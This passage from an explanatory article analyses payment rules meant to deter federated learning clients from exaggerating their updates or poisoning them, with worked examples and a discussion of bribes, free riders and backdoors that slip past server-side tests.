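Without the server's noise, the honest error would be 0.1, so closing most of the loophole removes half the benefit of collaborating. An attacker that has no use for the result can still ignore the punishment.

### Payments for clients with different data

Clients with different data have a reason to exaggerate their updates even if they don't compete. Chakarov and colleagues therefore base payments on the size of an update, not on its distance from the average:

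$$p_i = C\left(\|m_i\|^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\|m_j\|^2\right)$$

These payments also add up to zero. In the earlier example with four clients, the honest gradients at $x = 5/4$ are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. Client 1 would receive $1.3C$ for an honest update but would pay $48.7C$ if it tripled its gradient to 7.5. Client 3, whose honest gradient is the largest in magnitude, would pay $17.3C$ even if every client were honest.

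Chakarov and colleagues prove that, for losses with a single minimum, a client does best by staying close to honest when the other clients are honest. In their experiments with neural networks, the payment rule removed the incentive to exaggerate, and it also worked with federated averaging and with medians.

The proof assumes that clients never shrink their updates, but the formula rewards clients that do. If client 1 sent a zero update, it would still receive $7.6C$. A federation that used this rule would need another way to stop free riders.

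### Gains that payments don't reach

Both payment rules assume that a participant's reward depends only on how good the final models are, so they leave out gains such as a stolen customer list or a bribe. Suppose someone offers one of the ten hospitals a bribe worth 5 on the same scale to add its ten days of noise. The hospital now gains 6 in total, so $C$ must exceed 0.075 to deter it. At that level, the honest specialist hospital would expect to pay 0.96, compared with 0.26 at $C = 0.02$. The federation can't easily choose the right level because it doesn't know about the bribe. Insiders and operators of fake clients may also never have to pay the fines.

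Commey and colleagues propose paying only for updates that pass a test on the server's own data. An honest client spends 2 on training and receives 10, while a client whose update fails the test loses the 2. With half the clients flipping labels, the digit classifier stayed 96.7% accurate. But the simulated attackers kept attacking whether or not it paid, so this figure measures how well the test filters updates, not whether payment deters attacks. The test was also lenient, accepting any loss below 2.5. Under the usual measure of loss, a model that gave all ten digits equal probability would score 2.3 and collect the full reward.

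Their model counts only payments and training costs. Suppose an attacker also gains $B$ from outside the federation if its update gets through, which happens with probability $q$. Attacking then pays better than honest training, at the same cost, if

$$q\,(10 + B) > 10$$

For an attack to be worthwhile, the attacker's outside gain $B$ must exceed 90 if the test catches nine attacks in ten, but only 10 if it catches half. A well-made backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so its chance $q$ of passing the test is close to 1 and nearly any outside gain makes the attack worthwhile. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.
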